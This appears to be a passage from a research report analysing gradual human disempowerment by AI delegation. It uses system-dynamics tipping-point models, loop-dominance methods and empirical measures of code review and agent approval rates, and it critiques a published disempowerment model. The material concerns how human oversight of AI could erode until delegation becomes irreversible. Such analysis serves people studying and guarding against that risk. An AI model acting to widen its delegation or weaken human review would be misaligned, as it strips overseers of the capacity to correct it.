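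Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. In the competition model, a rule that kept the share of delegating organizations at or below 40 percent would be safe with c = 1 and s = 0.5, because delegation would shrink even without the rule. Once c rose above 1.25, the tipping point would fall below 40 percent, and only the rule would hold delegation back. If organizations stayed at the limit, a regulator would see the same 40 percent before and after c passed 1.25.

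RAND's measures describe the state of a system, so predicting where it is going would require combining them with a causal model. A formal account is still badly needed in military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment and suggests that forecasting methods might then detect it early.

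### A simulation of failing institutions

Subramanyam Sahoo attempts such a causal account in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Sahoo describes three connected mechanisms. AI systems that select which information gets attention make governments favor visible crises over slow dangers. Constant crises wear out the institutions that could plan ahead or challenge an AI's recommendation. The values built into AI systems then become fixed, because nobody is left who can revise them.

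The formal model covers mainly the second mechanism. If C is people's capacity to contest AI decisions and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, then

C next year = C × (1 − δ·D − α if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. Delegation rises as capacity (C) falls, which creates a reinforcing loop. It also rises with the amount of attention-grabbing news, an external input to the model. Sahoo reports that capacity passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Procedures such as registers for challenging AI decisions delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38. A full redesign of institutions leads to recovery.

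Sahoo describes the system as having two outcomes and says that high initial capacity lets people keep delegation in check. The published equation does not support this. In it, capacity can stay level if nobody delegates and people keep using it, but it can never rise. Any delegation lowers capacity, which increases delegation further, so every such path leads toward zero. High initial capacity delays this decline but does not create a second stable outcome or a basin boundary. The equation by itself also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full redesign, because it has no term for rebuilding capacity.

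This also explains why the results are so robust. When Sahoo varies δ from 0.03 to 0.15 and α from 0.02 to 0.15, the point of no return moves from 40–50 years to 8–12 years. The endpoint stays the same, as it would for any positive values of δ and α. The test shows how the timing depends on the parameters, but it is not evidence that the loss of capacity is inevitable.

The sources for the parameters are weak. Sahoo cites Lewandowsky and colleagues for the claim that complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, but the cited article is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo cites an article by Dominic Leggett for institutional losses during changes of leadership, but its title concerns superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also wrongly converts losses of 5 to 20 percent a month into an annual rate of 8 to 12 percent, when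 they amount to roughly 46 to 93 percent a year.

Sahoo also tests the idea on US federal spending, reporting that inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo puts this spending at 86 percent of the federal total in 2007, which cannot be right because the total was several trillion dollars. Even correct figures could not test whether delegation leads to lost capacity, because hardly any of these decisions were delegated to AI in that period. The timelines are best read as illustrations of an argument.

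### When harm becomes visible

Sahoo's equation contains no balancing loop. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička, criticises the same omission in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, arguing that they include only feedback that makes risks worse and treat people as onlookers. The criticism is too strong for Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and resistance but expect them to fail. It is still fair to ask whether resistance would grow as the harm did.

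Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effects of both movements were often short-lived. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better placed to organize, because many are highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Layoffs can also provoke resistance to AI if people believe AI caused them, even if the company had other reasons.

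In the competition model, such resistance makes s rise with delegation. If s = 0.5 + h·x, where h is the strength of the reaction, and c stays at 1, the tipping point is 0.5/(1 − h). With h = 0.25, it rises from 50 to 67 percent. At h = 0.5, it reaches 100 percent, and with any stronger reaction, delegation shrinks from every starting point below 100 percent. The earlier case of weakening oversight corresponds to h = −0.5. In this model, delegation can therefore take over or retreat depending on whether its spread makes people less or more vigilant.

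If harm grows faster than competitive pressure, delegation may stop partway. Suppose s = 0.2 + x², so that the reaction is weak at first and strong later. The tipping point is then 28 percent, and once delegation passes it, it rises to a stable 72 percent of organizations. An analyst who found reinforcing feedback dominant at 40 percent would be right to predict further growth, but not that every organization would eventually delegate.

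Resistance also takes time, and its speed can matter as much as its strength. Suppose 60 percent of organizations delegate, s starts at 0.5, and s moves gradually toward 0.5 + 0.25x as people notice the harm. If the adjustment time is one time unit, delegation peaks at about 61 percent and then declines. If it is five units, delegation passes the eventual tipping point of 67 percent before s reaches that level, and goes on to 100 percent. Harm that is hard to see, such as the agenda control Boudreaux describes, would lengthen the delay.

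Jedlička expects that opposition to AI could lead people whose income depends on AI companies to form a bloc with the money and political influence to defend the technology. This bloc would grow with delegation and push s back down. Jedlička also thinks the European Union, with its stronger labor protections, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States. Each would then have its own s/c and its own tipping point, so a single global threshold would describe neither.

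## Models with many loops and little data

The competition model has three loops. A model that also covered skill, trust, review and politics could have hundreds, and its author would have to find them and then rank them with little data on their strength. System dynamicists have made good progress on finding loops, but measuring them is much harder.

### Forrester's market growth model

In the 1960s, Jay Forrester advised young technology companies around Boston, and in 1968 he published a model of how they grow. *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, a textbook chapter on this model, describes the pattern it was meant to explain. Most new companies fail, others grow and then stagnate or go through repeated crises, and very few grow quickly for long.

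The main reinforcing loop runs through sales. Salespeople bring in orders, orders bring in revenue, and part of the revenue pays for more salespeople. Suppose, for illustration, that a salesperson costs $2,000 a month and the company sets aside $12 per unit sold for its sales budget. If each salesperson sells 400 units a month, each brings in enough to pay for 2.4 salespeople, so the sales force grows. If each sells fewer than 167, they don't cover their own cost, and the same loop shrinks the sales force.

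In one balancing loop, unfilled orders pile up, deliveries slow down and customers go elsewhere, so sales per person fall. In another, managers expand the factory when the wait exceeds their goal, which shortens the wait and lets growth continue. If managers get used to long waits and relax their goal, they expand too little, and the company can stagnate even in an unlimited market.

The full model has 10 stocks, 48 variables and 23 loops (Schoenberg 2019, *LoopX*). Schoenberg and colleagues needed less than a second of computing time to run Loops That Matter on this model and the others in their original paper. Presenting the results was harder, because a diagram with 48 variables is unreadable to anyone who doesn't already know the model.

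Schoenberg's software simplifies the diagram with two filters. The first keeps a variable only if at least one cause's share of the total influence on it changes enough during the simulation. The second keeps the stocks of any loop whose average share of the model's behavior is high enough. With the first filter at its strictest and the second off, the diagram keeps all 10 stocks and 23 loops but only two of the variables that are neither stocks nor flows. Then setting the second filter to 20 percent leaves seven stocks.

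The shares of all loops add up to 100 percent, so at most five loops can average at least 20 percent over the same period. A handful of loops therefore links seven of the ten stocks, and no single loop explains the company's history. But an average over the whole simulation doesn't show when each loop was strong, and a loop that mattered only during a crisis could fall below the filter.

Simplifying a diagram can also hide whether a link is positive or negative. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (Schoenberg and Eberlein, 2020) shows a simplified market growth diagram in which one link stands for several causal paths, some positive and some negative. The software colors such links gray. Lowering the variable filter by a hundredth of a percent separated the paths again.

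### Searching for the strongest loops

Analysts often study only an independent set of loops, as in the eigenvalue analyses in the factory section. Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020), in *Finding the Loops that Matter*, use an arms race between three countries to show what this can miss. Country A wants as many weapons as B and 90 percent as many as C. B wants as many as A and 110 percent as many as C. C wants 110 percent as many as A and 90 percent as many as B.

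Around each pair of countries, these ratios multiply to 1 or 0.99, so no pair can sustain an arms race alone. Around all three, the product is 1.21 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. The pairs and each country's own adjustment matter at first, but by about time 50 the two three-country loops dominate. The shortest independent set contains neither of these loops, as in the three-person model of the factory section. An analyst who studied only pairs of rival firms could wrongly conclude that a race to delegate would end by itself.

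Listing every loop solves this problem in small models. Large models have too many loops to list, so Eberlein and Schoenberg's algorithm searches for the strongest ones at each moment of the simulation. It starts from a stock and follows the outgoing links, strongest first, multiplying the link scores along the way. If it reaches a variable it has already reached with a higher score, it abandons the path. When it returns to the starting stock, it records a loop. It then repeats the search from the next stock.

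The shortcut works much like the search for the shortest route in navigation software, but it is less reliable here. In one of their examples, the search starts at a and reaches b by a roundabout path through d and c, with a score of 100. It ignores the direct link from a to b, which has a score of only 10. But the roundabout path has already used c, which it would need to get back to a. The search therefore misses the strongest loop, from a to b to c and back to a, which has a score of 1,000, and reports one with a score of 100.

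Eberlein and Schoenberg therefore compared the results with complete lists of loops where they could.

| Model | Loops in total | Loops found | Highest-ranked loop missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market growth | 19 | 19 | None |
| Service quality | 104 | 76 | 8th |
| Economic cycles | 494 | 261 | 22nd |
| World3-03, a model of global limits to growth | 330,574 | 2,709 | Unknown |
| Urban Dynamics, a model of a city | 43,722,744 | 20,172 | Unknown |

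The loops that the search missed were usually near copies of loops it found, with a few variables more or fewer. This is reassuring for the explanation as a whole, but nobody can check whether the same is true of the two largest models.

The number of loops also depends on how the model is written. The market growth model has 19 loops here and 23 in Schoenberg's count, which expands the software's built-in functions. Kampmann and Oliva counted 5,548 loops in their version of the economic cycles model, compared with 494 here.

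The search lists different loops when the model's parameters change, and this is its most awkward feature for studying delegation. A modeller who simulated strict and lax oversight might find the loss-of-skill loop in one list but not the other. Schoenberg and Eberlein added a function to the software that reports the score of any loop the modeller names, whether or not the search finds it.

Parameters can even change which loops are active. Schoenberg and Eberlein simulate a company that trains apprentices to replace departing workers. When managers take five time units to correct a shortage, two loops are active. When they take two, the number of workers falls to zero, which limits how many can leave and activates two more loops. A similar limit would apply to a firm that had no qualified reviewers left.

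### Loops that overlap or cancel

In their dominance analysis of the economic cycles model, Schoenberg and Eberlein reduced its 494 loops to a diagram with nine, which stand for 21 of the original loops and account for 59.7 percent of the model's behavior. Another 469 loops, each contributing less than 2 percent, together account for 31.2 percent.

They then followed one wave of inventory, which lasts about three and a half years. At the start, a single balancing loop dominates almost completely. In this loop, low inventory raises the backlog of orders, which leads firms to advertise jobs, and the new workers rebuild the inventory. As hiring slows, loops that act more gradually through costs and prices become important. The hiring loop then dominates again, until a loop through layoffs takes over as the growth or decline of the workforce begins to slow. The sequence occurs twice per wave,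 once while employment rises and once while it falls.

One reinforcing and one balancing loop in the diagram run through expected price increases. They have equal strength, so they cancel exactly, like the phantom loops in the water model, but together they make up 10.2 of the 59.7 percentage points. Later versions of the software remove such pairs by default.

In *Identifying Feedback Concepts Using Loops that Matter*, Schoenberg and Eberlein observe that larger models often have many significant loops but no clearly dominant one, because several loops do nearly the same thing. Their software merges two loops if they always have the same polarity, share at least one link, and have scores that are at least 99 percent correlated over the simulation. The merged loop has their combined strength. In the arms race model, this turns the two three-country loops into one.

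Any claim that competition "dominates" delegation can depend on how the modeller divides competition into loops. Suppose competitive pressure accounts for 60 percent of a model's behavior. If the modeller splits it into a loop through prices with 35 percent and a loop through recruitment with 25 percent, neither passes the 50 percent mark for dominance. The analyst can restore the original result by merging the loops, but only if they are similar enough or the analyst lowers the correlation threshold. Schoenberg and Eberlein leave it to the analyst to check that merged loops represent one idea.

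A loop can also change polarity during a simulation, as the stress loop did in the overloaded organization. The software then compares the loop's reinforcing and balancing strength over the whole run and labels the polarity unknown unless one of them makes up nearly all of the total. The label is accurate but doesn't show when the polarity changed, which is the important fact for an organization near collapse.

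### When the numbers are missing

Checking an analysis requires the model's equations, including its hand-drawn curves. *An Open-Source Python Replication of the Loop Impact Method* (2026) shows how easily these get lost. It rebuilds the algorithm that Hayward and Boswell wrote for the commercial program Stella. The algorithm was fully reproducible from their article, and on a simple model of limited growth, the times at which dominance shifted matched the published ones within 2 percent.

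The replication also covered the market growth model and a model of yeast, and discrepancies remained in both, which the paper attributes to lookup tables that the article did not disclose. A lookup table stores a curve as a list of points, such as the drop in sales at each delivery delay. The slope of that curve is part of a loop's gain, so two modellers with the same diagram and slightly different curves can get different dominance shifts.

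Even a small software setting can change the results. In the yeast model, cells multiply and produce alcohol, which eventually kills them. Schoenberg and colleagues found that reproduction dominated until time 51.5, alcohol's slowing of reproduction until 66, deaths from alcohol until 75, and natural deaths after that. But the formula for new cells becomes negative at high alcohol levels, so the reproduction loop briefly acts as another cause of death. Hayward and Boswell apparently used a setting that stops a flow from running backward, which removes the error and slightly changes the results.

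These are small models meant for others to reproduce. A model of delegation would need curves for trust, skill and pressure from rivals, and few people would agree on their shapes. Publishing the curves would at least let others see how much the conclusions depend on them.

### From arrows to simulations

Most accounts of AI's social effects contain no curves. They are causal loop diagrams, whose arrows show only whether one thing raises or lowers another, or prose that could be turned into such diagrams. Analysts sometimes look for the best place to intervene by treating a diagram as a network and counting connections, assuming that better-connected variables have more influence. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams leads to false inference* rejects this method. The long-wave model illustrates the problem, since its hoarding loop was connected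 to everything it needed and still had almost no effect.

*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* (2025) describes how to simulate a diagram without data. The user labels each variable as a stock, a constant, or an intermediate variable such as a flow. The diagram shows which links exist and whether they are positive or negative. The method treats their strengths as unknown, so it simulates the system with many possible values and tests an intervention at each point. It then ranks the interventions and gives a range of uncertainty for each.

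D2D's developers tested it by comparing its ranking with that of a model fitted to data. D2D agreed with the fitted model better than network analysis did, and it helped to distinguish strong points of intervention from weak ones. This is encouraging, but the fitted model used the same diagram and labels. The comparison therefore tests how much is lost by not knowing the arrows' strengths, not whether the arrows are right, which is in dispute for AI and delegation.

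The diagram by Hong and colleagues would be a natural candidate for loop dominance analysis. They interviewed 16 people aged 24 to 30 who work in information technology in China. In the productivity loop, AI raises output, managers expect more, and people rely on AI more to keep up. A trust loop and a skill loop also reinforce use. Two balancing loops limit use, one because extra work makes people resent AI and the other because opaque systems make them distrust it.

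Interviews are a good way to discover that such loops exist, but they provide little evidence of how strong the loops are. Of the 16 people interviewed, 12 described the productivity loop, 12 the workload loop, 13 the loop of trust and skill, and 13 the loop of control and lost discretion. These counts cannot be used to rank the loops by strength, because people may mention a weak influence as often as a strong one.

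The charts that accompany the diagram do not settle the question either. They show autonomy at work at around 80 percent from 2006 to 2020 and falling from 2021 to 2024, a decline that began before ChatGPT existed. The line divides into a path toward empowerment and a path toward control only in 2025 and 2026, after the data end. Hong and colleagues describe the diagram as conceptual and call for simulation models and for studies that follow workers over time.

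A small part of the diagram can show how sampling unknown strengths works. Here, A is reliance on AI, measured as the difference from its starting level, and N is the resentment that extra work causes. The following equations are this report's own illustration.

change in A per year = a·A − b·N

change in N per year = (A − N)/T

Here a is the strength of the productivity loop, b is the strength of the resentment loop, and T is the number of years that resentment takes to build up. Reliance returns to its starting level only if b is larger than a and a is smaller than 1/T. If every value of a and b between 0 and 1 is equally likely, reliance returns in 50 percent of cases when T is one year, 38 percent when it is two, and 22 percent when it is four.

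Hong and colleagues say that resentment acts with a delay, which they think explains why people who are enthusiastic early on don't foresee later burnout. An ordinary arrow does not show the length of this delay. The length matters so much in this example that measuring it would be a sensible priority. D2D is meant to give this kind of guidance about which data to collect next.

### What the ranges mean for a threshold

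A ranking of interventions can be reliable even when the threshold's location is almost unknown. In the competition model, the tipping point is s/c, where s is the cost of errors and oversight and c is the pressure from rivals. Cutting c by 10 percent raises the tipping point by 11 percent of its value, while raising s by 10 percent raises it by 10 percent. This holds for any values of s and c, so the ranking is certain even though the tipping point could be anywhere from near zero to beyond 100 percent.

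Suppose a modeller treats all values of s and c between 0 and 1 as equally likely and starts with 40 percent of organizations delegating. Delegation becomes universal in 20 percent of the simulations and disappears in the rest. If the modeller lets c range up to 2, delegation becomes universal in 40 percent. The 20 percent figure should not be reported as the risk of takeover, because it mostly reflects the range the modeller chose.

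An average is even less informative. In the first set of simulations, the average final share of delegating organizations is 20 percent, but no simulation ends at that level. An error bar around the average would suggest moderate delegation with some uncertainty, although the model allows only outcomes in which no organizations delegate or all of them do. For a system that may have a tipping point, a modeller should therefore report how many simulations end in each outcome and which parameter values separate the outcomes.

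The shape of each link matters as well as its strength. A plus sign on a link could mean a straight line, a curve that levels off, or one that rises steeply after a certain point. If every link is a straight line, the model cannot have two stable outcomes, however widely the modeller varies the strengths, so finding no tipping point in it is not evidence that the real system lacks one.

*Bridging Causal Loop Diagrams and Quantitative Simulation* (2026) addresses social systems in which important variables, such as trust, cannot be observed directly and surveys question different people each time. Its method fits a linear model to the surveys, using the arrows of a causal loop diagram as constraints. This could estimate how strongly trust and reliance on AI affect each other under present conditions, but a linear model could not locate a basin boundary.

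The same exercise could include loop dominance. Schoenberg and colleagues suggest calculating loop scores across many simulations with randomly drawn parameters, to measure how much a loop's dominance depends on the parameters, but they leave this for future work. For delegation, such a test would show whether competition dominates for most plausible parameter values or only for the ones the modeller prefers.

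### Measuring delegation and review

The obvious data to collect would be the share of work delegated over time. In the competition model, the odds of delegating (the share that delegates divided by the share that does not) grow at a rate of c·x − s. Plotting this growth rate against the share x would give a straight line with slope c and value −s at x = 0. In principle, a good record of adoption is therefore enough to estimate c and s, and with them the tipping point.

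Cheaper AI can produce almost the same line. Suppose that firms ignore one another and that the advantage of delegating rises by 0.1 per year as AI gets cheaper. If 10 percent of firms delegate at the start, 20 percent do so after four years and 73 percent after eight. If an analyst plots the advantage against the share every two years and fits a straight line, the slope is about 1.1. The slope is positive because both the share and the advantage rise with time, but the analyst would wrongly infer strong competitive pressure from it.

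Comparing industries in the same year would help, since they face similar AI prices but have different shares of delegating firms. The comparison could still mislead if AI is more useful in some industries, because that would raise both delegation and its advantage there.

Researchers can more directly measure how much one organization's adoption responds to its rivals' adoption. Firms may adopt in quick succession because they copy one another or because the same product became good enough for all of them. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs something that pushes only some firms to delegate, such as a subsidy in one region, and can then check whether their rivals elsewhere also delegate more.

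If one of ten rival firms adopts, and this raises the probability that each of the other nine will adopt by 3 percentage points, it leads to 0.27 further adoptions on average, and each of those leads to fewer again. Early on, the whole chain multiplies the original push by about 1.4 and then stops, like the government spending in the earlier example. At 12 points, each adoption leads to more than one other, and adoption keeps spreading until few holdouts remain. The threshold is about 11 points. An estimated range of 5 to 15 points would therefore show that firms copy one another, but not whether copying could sustain a takeover.

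Review is the easiest restraint for researchers to observe, because software companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is evidence against the simplest fear, that a rapid increase in AI-written work would cause a visible collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that the balancing loop through error correction is intact, because the share of changes reversed depends on both how many contain errors and how many of those errors people notice. If 4 percent of changes contained serious errors and people caught half of them, the firm would reverse 2 percent of changes. If the error rate doubled and people caught only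 a quarter, the firm would still reverse 2 percent, but the number of undetected errors per hundred changes would rise from two to six.

To separate the two, a firm could plant known errors in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers find. It could also record how long changes wait for review and how long reviewers spend on each one. The important relationship in the overload model is between the backlog and the rate of careful review. If a team has always worked faster under pressure, its records cover only the rising side of the hump and can't be used to locate the peak.

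The firm's order also limits what the study can show about delegation. Because management imposed the increase, researchers can learn how review responds to more AI-written work, but not how strongly rivals' adoption or lost skill would have driven delegation without the order.

Records of how people use AI agents could fill part of this gap. Agents often ask for permission before they act, and users can approve each step or let the agent continue alone. The share of steps that run without approval would measure delegation more precisely than the number of people with an AI subscription. If that share rose after a run of successful tasks, the rise would support the trust loop that Hong and colleagues describe.

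But experienced users differ from new ones partly because some people give up. Suppose that half of new users let the agent run alone 60 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, for an average of 40 percent. If half of the cautious group stops using the agent, the average among those who remain rises to 47 percent, although nobody has changed their behavior. Following the same people over time avoids this error. But their trust could also rise because the models improve, so the strongest test would randomly assign some users to approve each step for a few weeks, then let them choose and see whether they delegate less than the others.
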